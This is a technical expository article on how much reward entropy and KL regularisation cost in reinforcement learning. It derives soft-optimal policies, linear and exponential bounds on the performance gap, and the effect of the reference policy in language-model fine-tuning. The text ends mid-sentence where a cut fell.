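# The performance cost of entropy and KL regularisation in reinforcement learning

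## The regularised objective and what counts as its cost

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Entropy regularisation alters this aim by adding a bonus for randomness in the agent's choices, and KL regularisation alters it by subtracting a penalty for departing from some reference behaviour. Algorithms for robot control and for training language models use one or both. An agent that does perfectly on the altered aim will usually collect somewhat less reward than it could have. How much less depends on the weight of the bonus or penalty and on what is counted as a loss, which can differ between papers.

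### States, policies and values

The usual model of the agent's situation is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r(s,a) and moves to a next state s′, whose probability depends only on s and a. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Because rewards can continue forever, a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. A steady reward of 1 per step then adds up to 1/(1−γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. The factor 1/(1−γ) will recur, since a small loss at every step adds up in the same way.

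The value V^π(s) is the expected discounted reward from state s onwards under policy π. The Q-value Q^π(s,a) is the same quantity with the first action fixed at a. The best achievable values, which carry a star, satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q⋆(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V⋆(s′)], where V⋆(s) = max over a of Q⋆(s,a).

A greedy policy always takes an action with the highest Q-value. If the Q-values are the true Q⋆, the greedy policy is optimal and doesn't need to be random.

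### The altered objective and its solution

Entropy measures how random a policy is in a given state: H(π) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), summed over actions, with natural logarithms. It is zero for a policy that always takes the same action and reaches its maximum, log|A|, for a policy that chooses uniformly among all |A| actions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much a policy differs from a reference policy: KL(π‖ref) = Σ π(a|s) log(π(a|s)/ref(a|s)). It is zero only when the two policies agree, and infinite if π gives any probability to an action the reference never takes.

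The regularised objective charges the agent for that divergence at every step:

maximise E[ Σ γ^t ( r(s,a) − τ KL(π‖ref) ) ], summed over steps t.

The weight τ is the temperature. Language model researchers write it as β and call it the KL coefficient, but the mathematics is the same.

For a single decision the solution takes a few lines, which Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, set out. Define a candidate policy π_τ by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r(a)/τ) and rescaling so that the results sum to one. Writing out the divergence between an arbitrary policy π and this candidate, and rearranging, gives

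E_π[r] − τ KL(π‖ref) = τ log E_ref[exp(r/τ)] − τ KL(π‖π_τ).

The left side is the objective. On the right, the first term does not depend on π, and the second subtracts a divergence, which is never negative. So the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which means π = π_τ, and its maximum is the first term.

With many steps the same argument applies in every state, with Q-values in place of immediate rewards. The result is the soft Bellman equation:

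Q_τ(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V_τ(s′)], where V_τ(s) = τ log Σ ref(a|s) exp(Q_τ(s,a)/τ).

The maximum of the ordinary equation has given way to a "log-sum-exp", a smoothed maximum. As τ falls towards zero it approaches the highest Q-value among the actions the reference allows, and as τ grows it approaches the reference policy's average. V_τ and Q_τ are soft values: they count the penalty as if it were part of the reward. The policy that attains them is the soft-optimal policy,

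π_τ(a|s) ∝ ref(a|s) · exp(Q_τ(s,a)/τ).

Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019), in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, prove for a broad family of regularisers that each application of the soft Bellman equation shrinks the error in a value estimate by at least the factor γ, as the ordinary equation does, so iteration converges to a single answer. The regularised process has exactly one optimal policy at each positive temperature, whereas an ordinary decision process can have many. Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this one policy is suboptimal for the original problem. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the exponential form through control theory in the 2000s and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning around 2010, and remarks that researchers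 fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

### An entropy bonus is a KL penalty plus a constant

If the reference is the uniform policy, the two kinds of regularisation nearly coincide. Substituting ref(a|s) = 1/|A| into the definition of the divergence gives

τ H(π) = τ log|A| − τ KL(π‖uniform).

An agent with an entropy bonus therefore has the same objective as an agent with a KL penalty towards uniform, plus τ log|A| at every step. Over an endless discounted run the extra comes to τ log|A|/(1−γ) whatever the policy does, so both agents have the same soft-optimal policy. (The endless run matters. If an episode can stop early, the constant becomes a payment for staying in play. With four actions and τ = 0.1 it is worth about 0.14 per extra step, and the two optimal policies can then differ.)

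The constant does not affect behaviour, but it determines whether the soft values lie above or below the unregularised optimum V⋆. Because entropy is never negative, a bonus can only raise the best attainable total, so V_τ lies between V⋆ and V⋆ + τ log|A|/(1−γ). With a KL penalty, which can only lower the total, V_τ lies between V⋆ − τ log|A|/(1−γ) and V⋆. Both ranges follow from a general result of Geist and colleagues. A claim that soft values "overestimate" or "underestimate" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which convention it uses.

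### Lost reward and shifted values

The performance gap of a policy π is the non-negative quantity V⋆(s) − V^π(s), the best achievable expected reward minus the expected reward that π collects, with no bonus or penalty in either term. The cost of regularisation at its optimum is the gap of the soft-optimal policy π_τ. Müller and Cayci (2024) study this quantity in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*. They multiply all values by 1−γ, so their figures must be divided by 1−γ before comparison with most others.

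V_τ includes the regularisation term and V⋆ counts only reward, so the difference between them is not itself a loss of reward.

In a problem with one state, one decision and two actions with rewards 1 and 0, the best policy always takes the first action and earns 1. With τ = 1, the soft-optimal policy takes that action with probability e/(e+1), about 0.73.

| | Entropy bonus | KL penalty to uniform |
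|---|---|---|
| Expected reward of the soft-optimal policy | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Bonus or penalty | +0.58 | −0.11 |
| Soft value | 1.31 | 0.62 |
| Soft value minus best true value | +0.31 | −0.38 |
| Performance gap | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The two soft values differ by log 2 ≈ 0.69, although the policy and the gap are identical. Neither +0.31 nor −0.38 measures how much reward the agent gives up. If the same choice recurred forever with γ = 0.9, every entry would be ten times as large.

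With an entropy bonus, the true value of the soft-optimal policy is at most the best achievable true value, which is at most the optimal soft value. Cen, Cheng and colleagues (2020) derive this ordering in one line in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization*. An agent's soft value can therefore exceed the best achievable true value even when the reward it actually collects falls short of it.

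The same ambiguity affects results about learning speed. In *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analyse problems with a single state and K actions of unknown reward. They measure regret, the total shortfall over T rounds of learning. Under strong regularisation, regularised regret, which is measured on the regularised objective against the soft-optimal policy, grows only with the square of log T. Ordinary regret, which is measured in plain reward against the best action, grows in the worst case like √(KT). Because the two rates use different benchmarks, the gap between them does not show how much reward regularisation saves. In the two-action example, an agent that played the soft-optimal policy from the first round would have zero regularised regret, but after 1,000 rounds it would have forgone about 269 units of reward. Ji and colleagues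 warn that an algorithm with logarithmic regularised regret may do poorly on ordinary regret. Cen and colleagues give a similar caution about their own convergence rates, which measure progress towards the soft optimum.

### Why anyone pays

Agents estimate Q-values from limited data, so the estimates are always a little wrong. Suppose two actions have estimated values of 0.51 and 0.50, and a new batch of data swaps them. A greedy policy goes from always taking the first action to never taking it, although each estimate changed by only 0.01. A soft policy at τ = 0.1 goes from taking it 52.5% of the time to 47.5%, and higher temperatures make the shift smaller. The soft policy gives up some reward, but its behaviour changes in proportion to the agent's value estimates. This matters most when other parts of the system, such as the data the agent collects next, depend on that behaviour.

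### Fixed references and limits on each update

The loss of reward described so far comes from penalising distance from a fixed reference. Many algorithms instead penalise or cap the distance between each new policy and the previous one. This need not change the optimum, because the distance is zero once the policy stops changing. In the two-action example with τ = 1, suppose the agent starts from the uniform policy and uses the previous policy as the reference at each update. The probability of the better action rises to 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95 over the first three updates, and passes 0.99 at the fifth. The agent loses some reward because it learns more slowly, but this loss shrinks to zero as training continues. With the fixed reference, the probability stays at 0.73 however long the agent trains.

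*A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Neu, Gómez and Jonsson, 2017) proves that an exact version of trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a well-known algorithm of this kind, converges to the truly optimal policy. The paper also reports an experiment in a small grid world with rewards of 5, 50 and 200 at increasing distances from the start. Methods with a moving reference or a falling temperature sometimes found the path to the reward of 200 at intermediate settings. A method with a fixed uniform reference and a fixed temperature did not learn the optimal policy at any setting tested. The experiment is weaker evidence than the proof because the agents were also learning the grid's dynamics from samples, so poor exploration could explain part of the failure.

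### The penalty in language-model training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known use of a fixed reference. People compare responses from a language model, a second model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses that this reward model scores highly. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained on the reward r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/ref(y|x)) for a prompt x and response y, where the reference is the model before reinforcement learning. Averaged over responses, the subtracted term is β times the KL divergence. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, used the same penalty, with a model already fine-tuned on human demonstrations as the reference. In practice, the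 penalty applies to each token (a word or piece of a word) as the model produces it, while the reward usually arrives only at the end of the response, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty partly as an entropy bonus and partly to keep the policy in the range of text where the reward model's scores are valid. The score is a proxy for the quality that people care about, and a policy that strays far enough can raise the proxy while the true reward falls. At the soft optimum, the penalty can only lower proxy reward or leave it unchanged, but it can raise or lower true reward, so a gap measured in proxy reward may not be a real loss. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" that limits how far the policy can follow a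 faulty proxy but does not repair the proxy. It also notes that some recent large-scale training for reasoning has dropped the penalty.

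## How much reward a soft-optimal policy loses at a given temperature

The loss depends on how the temperature τ compares with the action gap Δ, the difference in value between the best action and the next best. A soft-optimal policy almost never takes an action that is worse by many multiples of τ. It often takes actions that are worse by a small fraction of τ, but these lose little reward. Most of the loss comes from actions between these extremes. The loss has an exact formula for a single decision, but only bounds are available for a sequence of decisions. One bound is proportional to τ and another shrinks exponentially as τ falls, but the two are consistent.

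The reference policy is uniform throughout, so an entropy bonus and a KL penalty lead to the same behaviour.

### One decision with two actions

Suppose one action pays Δ more than the other. The soft-optimal policy takes the worse action with probability 1/(1+exp(Δ/τ)), and each time it does so it loses Δ. The performance gap is therefore

loss = Δ / (1 + exp(Δ/τ)).

At τ = 0.1, a gap of 0.01 between two actions loses the policy about 0.005 in expected reward, because it picks the worse action almost half the time but loses only 0.01 each time. With a gap of 0.5, it loses about 0.003, because it picks the worse action less than 1% of the time. With a gap of 0.13, it loses 0.028, several times more than in either of the other cases.

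With x = Δ/τ, the loss is τ · x/(1+e^x). Setting the derivative to zero gives (x−1)e^x = 1, so the loss is largest at x ≈ 1.28, where it is about 0.28τ. An agent choosing once between two actions therefore never loses more than 0.28τ on average, whatever the rewards are. The loss of 0.27 in the earlier example, with rewards of 1 and 0 and τ = 1, was close to this maximum.

### One decision with many actions

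With more actions there are more ways to go wrong. Let L be the expected loss and Δ_i the gap between the best action and action i. If action i becomes slightly worse, each choice of it costs more, but the policy also chooses it less often. Differentiating the loss with respect to Δ_i gives

π_τ(i) · (1 − (Δ_i − L)/τ).

This is positive when Δ_i is below τ + L and negative when it is above. The worst case therefore has one best action and n−1 inferior actions that all have the same gap, τ + L. *Permute-and-Flip* (2020) proves the same fact for the exponential mechanism, the standard rule for choosing an option at random while protecting the privacy of the underlying data. The exponential mechanism uses the same formula as a soft-optimal policy.

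For rewards of this form the loss is τ · x(n−1)/(e^x + n−1), again with x = Δ/τ. Its maximum satisfies (x−1)e^(x−1) = (n−1)/e. The solution uses the Lambert function W, where W(z) is the number w for which w·e^w = z. The worst gap is τ(1 + W((n−1)/e)), and the loss at that gap is

worst-case loss = τ · W((n−1)/e).

Papers more often quote the simpler bound τ log n, where n is the number of actions. It holds because the soft-optimal policy maximises expected reward plus τ times entropy. Always taking the best action gives the maximum reward and zero entropy, so the soft-optimal policy's total must be at least the maximum reward. Its loss of reward is therefore at most τ times its entropy, which is at most τ log n. *Optimal Approximation -- Smoothness Tradeoffs for Soft-Max Functions* (2020) gives the equivalent result that a temperature of δ/log n is low enough to keep the expected loss below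 δ.

| Actions | Worst-case loss | Simple bound τ log n | Gap in the worst case | Chance of taking the best action there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28τ | 0.69τ | 1.28τ | 78% |
| 10 | 1.10τ | 2.30τ | 2.10τ | 48% |
| 100 | 2.63τ | 4.61τ | 3.63τ | 28% |
| 1,000 | 4.42τ | 6.91τ | 5.42τ | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 10.47τ | 13.82τ | 11.47τ | 9% |

No set of rewards reaches the simple bound. Reaching it would require entropy log n, and so a uniform policy, but the soft-optimal policy is uniform only when all actions have the same reward, and then the loss is zero. Still, the bound is never far off: it overstates the worst-case loss by a factor of about 2.5 for two actions and 1.6 for a thousand. The worst-case loss does grow with the number of actions. In the worst case with a thousand actions, the best action is 226 times as likely as any single inferior one, but the 999 inferior actions together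 are still more likely than it is.

These losses are averages. The policy gives every action some probability, so it can still choose a bad one at any temperature above zero. *Optimal Approximation* makes this point about the exponential mechanism, whose guarantee holds for the expected loss and not for each outcome.

### Continuous actions

A robot's motor command is a number on a continuous scale, so there is no next best action and no gap. The standard model is a reward that falls off quadratically around the best action a⋆:

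r(a) = r⋆ − (k/2)(a − a⋆)².

When the reward is quadratic around the best action a⋆ with curvature k, the soft-optimal policy has a density proportional to exp(r(a)/τ), which is a Gaussian with mean a⋆ and variance τ/k. Its expected loss is k/2 times the variance, or τ/2. This doesn't depend on k, because a larger k makes a given error lose more reward but reduces the policy's variance in proportion. With d action dimensions the loss is dτ/2, even if the curvature differs between directions. For example, with six dimensions and τ = 0.2, the expected loss is 0.6 per decision.

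The best action is the mean of the distribution, so an agent that trains with random actions but then plays the mean loses nothing.

The loss of τ/2 per dimension is the same in any units, but the entropy of a continuous distribution changes if the actions are measured in millimetres instead of metres, and it can be negative. The optimal soft value minus the best true value is (τ/2)·log(2πτ/k) per dimension, which is positive or negative depending on the units.

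Wang, Zariphopoulou and Zhou (2018), in *Exploration versus exploitation in reinforcement learning*, extend the result to continuous time. In their model the state drifts at a rate linear in the state and the action, random noise disturbs it by an amount also linear in both, and the reward is quadratic. Reward at time t counts with weight e^(−ρt), so 1/ρ plays the part that 1/(1−γ) plays in discrete time. They define the cost of exploration as the best achievable reward minus the reward of the soft-optimal policy with the entropy term removed, which is the performance gap. For a single action dimension it comes to exactly

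τ/(2ρ).

The loss does not depend on any parameter of the dynamics or the reward. For example, at τ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.1, the loss is 1 for every such system and starting state.

The proof compares the solutions with and without the entropy bonus. Their value functions differ only by a constant, so both agents rank states identically. The regularised optimal policy is Gaussian in each state, and its mean is the action the unregularised agent would take. Its variance is τ divided by an effective curvature, which combines the immediate cost of a deviation with the long-run harm of the extra noise it causes. The variance shrinks if actions add more noise to the system, which Wang and colleagues take to mean that a more volatile environment needs less exploration. The loss is unchanged, because the smaller variance offsets the larger cost of each deviation. The result assumes that the discount rate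 is high enough, given how fast the state can grow, for the problem to have a well-behaved solution.

The same reasoning works in discrete time. With linear dynamics and a quadratic reward, the soft-optimal policy loses dτ/2 at each step, for a discounted total of dτ/(2(1−γ)), where d is the number of action dimensions. For d = 6, τ = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, the total loss is 60.

These results depend on the reward being quadratic. If reward falls off linearly at the same rate on both sides of the best action, the loss is still proportional to τ, but it is τ per dimension instead of τ/2. If the two slopes differ, playing the mean action no longer avoids the whole loss. Suppose reward falls ten times as steeply to the right of the best action as to the left, as it might for a car driving near a cliff edge. The soft-optimal distribution then puts most of its probability on the left. Actions sampled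 from it lose τ on average and the mean action loses 0.9τ, so playing the mean avoids only a tenth of the loss.

### The linear bound for many steps

The simple bound carries over to a sequence of decisions in three steps. With an entropy bonus:

1. V⋆ ≤ V_τ, because the bonus is never negative.
2. V_τ = V^(π_τ) + τ × (the discounted entropy of π_τ), by the definition of the soft value.
3. The discounted entropy is at most log|A|/(1−γ), because no step contributes more than log|A|.

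Together these give

0 ≤ V⋆ − V^(π_τ) ≤ τ log|A| / (1−γ).

Cen and colleagues use this argument for entropy, and Geist and colleagues prove a version for any bounded regulariser. Their version replaces log|A| with the difference between the regulariser's largest and smallest values. That difference is the same for an entropy bonus and a KL penalty towards uniform, so the bound is the same for both.

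With four actions, γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward is at most 100. The bound on the loss is 1.39 at τ = 0.01, 13.9 at τ = 0.1 and 139 at τ = 1, and the last of these is more than any policy could lose. The bound guarantees a loss of at most 1 only if τ is no higher than about 0.007. Cen and colleagues recommend a quarter of the temperature that this bound alone would allow, partly to leave room for error from unfinished training.

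The loss can scale with 1/(1−γ), as the bound allows. If the same decision recurs forever and actions have no effect on the state, the agent repeats the one-decision loss at every step, and the worst-case discounted total is τ·W((|A|−1)/e)/(1−γ). With four actions this is 0.60τ/(1−γ), while the linear bound is 1.39τ/(1−γ). So a bound that uses only the temperature, the number of actions and the discount factor cannot be much tighter than the linear one.

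A bound that uses more information can be tighter. Müller and Cayci state a version that replaces log|A| with the divergence of the nearest optimal policy from the reference, and it also covers non-uniform references. If the reference is uniform and k actions are tied for best in every state, an optimal policy can choose evenly among them, and the bound falls to τ log(|A|/k)/(1−γ). With 500 of 1,000 actions tied for best, that is 0.69τ/(1−γ) instead of 6.9τ/(1−γ).

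### The exponential rate

In the two-action formula, the loss at a fixed gap shrinks like exp(−Δ/τ) as τ falls, much faster than linearly. Müller and Cayci prove that the same holds for any decision process with finitely many states and actions, provided that every state remains reachable. They define Δ as the smallest non-zero gap over all states and actions, and bound the loss above and below by terms that shrink like exp(−Δ/τ), up to factors that are powers of τ. Because of the lower bound, the exponential rate cannot be improved.

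Their values include a factor of 1−γ, which changes the size of the performance gap. The temperature needs no conversion because the factor multiplies the reward and the penalty alike, and the action gap Δ needs none because their definition divides the factor out.

The proof follows the soft-optimal policy as the temperature falls. Write t = 1/τ, so that t = 0 is the reference policy and large t is nearly optimal. With a KL penalty, t·V_τ is the most an agent can collect if its reward at each step is t·r minus the divergence. Increasing t slightly raises this maximum at a rate equal to the plain reward of the current best policy. (The policy also changes, but near a maximum small changes of policy have no first-order effect.) The same holds for t·Q_τ, with the first action fixed. Because log π_τ(a|s) equals log ref(a|s) + t(Q_τ(s,a) − V_τ(s)), it follows that

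d/dt log π(a|s) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s), where π is the soft-optimal policy at temperature 1/t.

The right side, called the advantage, measures how much better action a is than the policy's average behaviour, counting only reward and not the penalty. So as the temperature falls, the soft-optimal policy shifts probability towards actions with a positive advantage and away from those with a negative one.

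Müller and Cayci show that as the temperature falls, the soft-optimal policy follows a gradient flow of the unregularised reward. It always moves in the direction that increases this reward fastest, with distance between policies measured as in the natural policy gradient method. Lowering the temperature therefore never reduces the policy's unregularised reward.

The exponential rate comes from the late part of this path. Once the policy is close to optimal, an inferior action's advantage is close to −Δ_a, the negative of its gap. Its log-probability therefore falls by about Δ_a per unit of t, so its probability shrinks like exp(−Δ_a t) = exp(−Δ_a/τ). The performance gap is the discounted sum of the gaps of the inferior actions that the policy takes, so it shrinks at the rate of the slowest exponential, which is that of the action with the smallest gap.

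The powers of τ arise because the advantage is only approximately −Δ_a. Müller and Cayci use the linear bound to show that the two differ by at most a multiple of 1/t. Added up along the path, these differences grow at most like log t, and exponentiating turns that into a power of t.

### How low the temperature must be

That power can be very large. If each state has a single best action, it is log|A|/(1−γ) in the upper bound, or about 139 for four actions and γ = 0.99. With Δ = 0.1 and τ = 0.01, the exponential factor is about 0.00005 but the other factor is about 10^277, so the upper bound is useless at that temperature.

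A more direct argument gives a better constant. V_τ differs from V⋆ by at most τ log|A|/(1−γ), always in the same direction, so differences between soft Q-values are wrong by at most γ times that amount. The chance of taking an action with gap Δ is therefore at most

|A|^(γ/(1−γ)) · exp(−Δ/τ).

The first factor no longer depends on τ, but in the example it is still 4^99, or about 4 × 10^59. The exponential outweighs it only when τ is below Δ/137, or about 0.0007.

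Some problems do need a temperature that low. Suppose an agent must choose between two branches. On the first, only one of the four actions is good at each later step. The second yields 0.1 less total reward, but all four actions are equally good at every later step. Choosing uniformly among them earns an entropy bonus of τ log 4 per step, or 137τ when discounted to the moment of choice. At τ = 0.01 this is 1.37, far more than the 0.1 difference in reward, so the agent takes the second branch almost every time, even though the temperature is a tenth of the action gap. It prefers the first branch only when τ falls below about 0.0007. The loss is just 0.1, well within the linear bound of 1.39. But over a long horizon, a temperature below the action gap is not enough for the exponential rate to apply.

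If actions do not affect the future, there is no such distortion, and a temperature moderately below the gap is enough. The next table shows a decision that recurs forever with γ = 0.99 and four actions, one of which gives 0.1 more reward than each of the others.

| Temperature | Actual loss | Linear bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3 | 139 |
| 0.1 | 5.2 | 13.9 |
| 0.05 | 2.9 | 6.9 |
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 2.8 |
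| 0.01 | 0.0014 | 1.4 |
| 0.005 | 0.00000006 | 0.7 |

At high temperatures the loss levels off near 7.5, the loss of a uniformly random policy, and the linear bound is far too high. When the temperature τ is about equal to the gap or half of it, the bound is within a factor of three of the loss. At lower temperatures the loss drops sharply, and the bound is again far too high, this time because it does not depend on the gap.

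The linear bound and the exponential rate are consistent because they apply to different cases. At a given temperature τ, the linear bound covers all possible rewards, and some of these always have gaps close to τ. The exponential rate covers one fixed set of rewards as τ goes to zero, so τ eventually falls far below every gap. If the gaps are unknown, or some are smaller than τ, the linear bound is the one to rely on.

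### Which optimal policy the limit reaches

A decision process can have many optimal policies. Müller and Cayci show that, as τ falls to zero, the soft-optimal policies approach the optimal policy with the smallest divergence from the reference, averaged over the states that the policy itself visits. For a uniform reference, this is the one with the largest discounted sum of entropy over the whole run.

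This limiting policy chooses evenly among the optimal actions when there is a single decision. With several decisions it may not, although they describe it that way in one passage, because an optimal action can lead to states with more or fewer optimal choices. Suppose two actions are tied for best. The first leads to a state with three optimal actions and the second to a state with only one, and after that the two paths are alike. With γ = 0.9, the policy takes the first action with probability 3^0.9/(3^0.9 + 1), or about 0.73. It loses no reward by favouring the first action, since both are optimal.

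### Regularisers other than entropy

The exponential rate comes from using entropy and does not hold for every regulariser. Suppose the penalty is instead τ/2 times the sum of squared action probabilities. With two actions, the policy then takes the better one with probability 1/2 + Δ/(2τ), capped at 1, so it loses no reward when τ is at or below the gap Δ. For any number of actions, the general bound of Geist and colleagues limits the loss under this penalty to less than τ/(2(1−γ)).

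A logarithmic barrier adds τ times the sum of the logarithms of the action probabilities, which heavily penalises any probability near zero. At a low temperature, an action with gap Δ_a keeps a probability of about τ/Δ_a. The policy therefore loses about τ on every inferior action, whatever its gap, and the total loss remains proportional to τ as τ approaches zero. Müller and Cayci prove matching upper and lower rates for a family of penalties that includes this barrier. All of these penalise small probabilities more steeply than entropy does, and the loss under them shrinks only as a power of τ.

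The same value of τ has different effects under different penalties, so these results do not show that one penalty is better. A policy that gives an action zero probability also loses some of the randomness that regularisation was meant to provide.

### Small gaps in large problems

Because Δ is the smallest non-zero gap in any state, a single state where a suboptimal action is nearly as good as the best one sets the exponential rate for the whole problem. Large problems contain many such states, and discounting creates more. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, and a step in the wrong direction delays it by two steps. That mistake lowers the discounted return by about 0.007 when the goal is 100 steps away and by about 0.00013 when it is 500 steps away. The exponential rate applies only at temperatures well below 0.00013. At a temperature of 0.01, an agent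 500 steps from the goal would hardly favour right steps over wrong ones.

The temperature usually can't be set to suit the gap Δ in advance because, as Müller and Cayci acknowledge, finding Δ generally means solving the original problem first.

The smallest gap is also a poor guide to the typical loss, because mistakes on close calls are cheap. A better picture comes from asking how the gaps are distributed. Suppose an agent faces many separate two-action decisions, with gaps spread evenly between 0 and 1. Averaging the two-action formula over these gaps gives, for τ well below 1,

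average loss ≈ (π²/12) τ² ≈ 0.82 τ²,

where π is the number 3.14159 and not a policy. At τ = 0.1 the average loss is 0.008, and at τ = 0.01 it is 0.00008. Halving the temperature divides the loss by four. The reason is that the share of decisions with gaps near τ is itself proportional to τ, and each of those costs a fraction of τ. With a million such decisions the smallest gap is around one in a million. The exponential rate takes over only at temperatures below that, where the average loss is already less than a trillionth.

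This average is for isolated decisions with two actions. The loss is higher when more actions are close to the best. With continuous actions, there are always others within τ of the best, however low the temperature, and for a quadratic reward the loss is τ/2 per dimension.

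## How the cost of a KL penalty depends on the reference policy

With a uniform reference, the worst-case loss grows with the number of actions. A language model has a very large number of possible responses, so a penalty for deviating from a uniform reference would outweigh the reward. Its reference is instead a model that already writes sensible text and sometimes gives good answers. The loss at a given KL coefficient β then depends mainly on how much probability the reference assigns to the best answers.

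### A bound for any reference

The linear bound extends to any reference. With π⋆ for an optimal policy and π_β for the soft-optimal one, Müller and Cayci derive it from two inequalities:

best reward − β KL(π⋆‖ref) ≤ reward of π_β − β KL(π_β‖ref) ≤ reward of π_β.

The first holds because π_β maximises the regularised objective, and the second because a divergence is never negative. Rearranging gives

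performance gap ≤ β · KL(π⋆‖ref).

For a sequence of decisions, the divergence is the discounted sum of the divergences at the states that π⋆ visits. If several policies are optimal, the one closest to the reference gives the tightest bound.

For a single decision, let p0 be the probability that the reference picks one of the best answers. The closest optimal policy is the reference restricted to those answers, with their probabilities divided by p0. Each of them becomes 1/p0 times as likely, so the divergence is log(1/p0) and the bound is β log(1/p0). If the reference is uniform over n answers and only one is best, the bound is β log n.

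A language model's whole response counts as one decision here, although the penalty applies to each token. The log-ratios of the tokens add up to the log-ratio of the response, so the total penalty is the same either way if there is no discounting.

### Rewards of 0 and 1

A verifiable reward is often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The soft-optimal policy then multiplies the reference probability of every correct answer by exp(1/β), leaves the wrong answers alone, and rescales. If p is its probability of success,

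p/(1−p) = exp(1/β) · p0/(1−p0).

The penalty therefore lets the log-odds of success rise by exactly 1/β. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) derives this formula. The best achievable reward is 1, so the performance gap is 1 − p.

| Reference's success rate p0 | KL coefficient β | Success rate at the soft optimum | Performance gap | General bound β log(1/p0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
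| 0.01 | 0.1 | 99.55% | 0.0045 | 0.46 |
| 0.000001 | 0.1 | 2.2% | 0.98 | 1.38 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 6.9% | 0.93 | 2.30 |

With the same coefficient of 0.1, the trained policy loses about half a percent of the reward in the first row and about 98% in the second. It succeeds half the time when the reference's odds of success equal exp(−1/β). It therefore fails more often than it succeeds when p0 is below about exp(−1/β), which is 0.14 at β = 0.5, 0.000045 at β = 0.1 and two in a billion at β = 0.05. The change around this threshold is fairly sharp, since an 81-fold increase in the reference's odds takes the trained policy's success rate from 10% to 90%.

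In the first row, the general bound is about a hundred times the actual loss. In the other two rows it exceeds 1, which is more than any policy could lose. The bound falls below 1 exactly when p0 rises above exp(−1/β), so it gives the correct threshold but little indication of how small the loss is above that point.

These figures assume a reward of 1 for a correct answer. If the reward is R, the log-odds of a correct answer rise by R/β, so doubling the reward has the same effect on the policy as halving β.

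Training normally uses one coefficient for many prompts, but the reference policy's success rate varies widely between them, and nearly all of the lost performance is on prompts where that rate is very low. At β = 0.1, a prompt that the reference answers correctly one time in ten ends at 99.96% accuracy, and one that it answers correctly one time in a thousand ends at 95.7%. If the reference succeeds only once in 100,000 attempts, the final accuracy is 18%, and if it succeeds once in ten million, the final accuracy is 0.2%.

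For the same reason, the same coefficient leads to different success rates with different reference policies. Dymetman calculates that a target of 90% success requires β = 0.23 if the reference succeeds 10% of the time and β = 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. A reference that already succeeds 90% of the time needs no reward. Dymetman suggests choosing the target success rate first, estimating the reference's success rate p0 from samples, and solving for β. This works only if p0 is large enough to estimate, since at one success in a million, the first correct sample takes about a million attempts on average.

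p0 is often small for long answers. If an answer is correct only when every step is correct, and the reference gets each step right with probability 0.9, then p0 is 0.9 to the power of the number of steps. At β = 0.1, the soft-optimal policy succeeds 99% of the time on 50 steps, 37% on 100 steps and about 0.002% on 200. Success falls because the divergence needed to obtain the reward grows with every step, while the reward stays at 1.

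Consistent with this formula, *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that a KL penalty preserves diversity and helps generalisation when the starting model is already capable, but can hinder learning when that model is weak.

### Each further unit of reward costs more divergence

The scores of a learned reward model vary continuously, and a simple description is that they follow a normal distribution under the reference, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Multiplying this distribution by exp(r/β) and completing the square gives another normal distribution with the same standard deviation and a mean of μ + σ²/β. The gain in expected reward is therefore σ²/β. The divergence between two normal distributions with equal variance is the squared difference of their means divided by 2σ², so here it is σ²/(2β²). Eliminating β gives

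gain = σ · √(2·KL).

With σ = 1, the first unit of reward gained adds 0.5 to the divergence, the second adds 1.5, the third 2.5 and the fourth 3.5. Halving β doubles the reward gain and quadruples the divergence. At the soft optimum, the penalty (β times the divergence) is always half the reward gain.

If the reference's rewards have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, no policy at a given divergence can gain more than in the normal case, σ·√(2·KL). By the identity from the single-decision derivation, expected reward minus β·KL is at most β log E_ref[exp(r/β)] for any policy and any β, and for such rewards this is at most μ + σ²/(2β). The gain is therefore at most β·KL + σ²/(2β), and minimising this over β gives the bound. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves the bound and notes that a better training algorithm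 cannot beat it, because it depends only on the tails of the reward under the reference. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) applies the same bound to the regularised objective and finds that the most favourable divergence is σ²/(2β²), as in the normal case.

A simple way to approach the limit is to draw N responses from the reference and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. Mroueh shows that the resulting policy's divergence from the reference is at most log N − (N−1)/N. For N = 100 this bound is 3.6, and the limit on the gain at that divergence is 2.69σ. The best of 100 normally distributed scores is on average 2.51σ above the mean, or 93% of the limit.

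For rewards that are not normal, the square root is only an upper bound. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give an exact formula:

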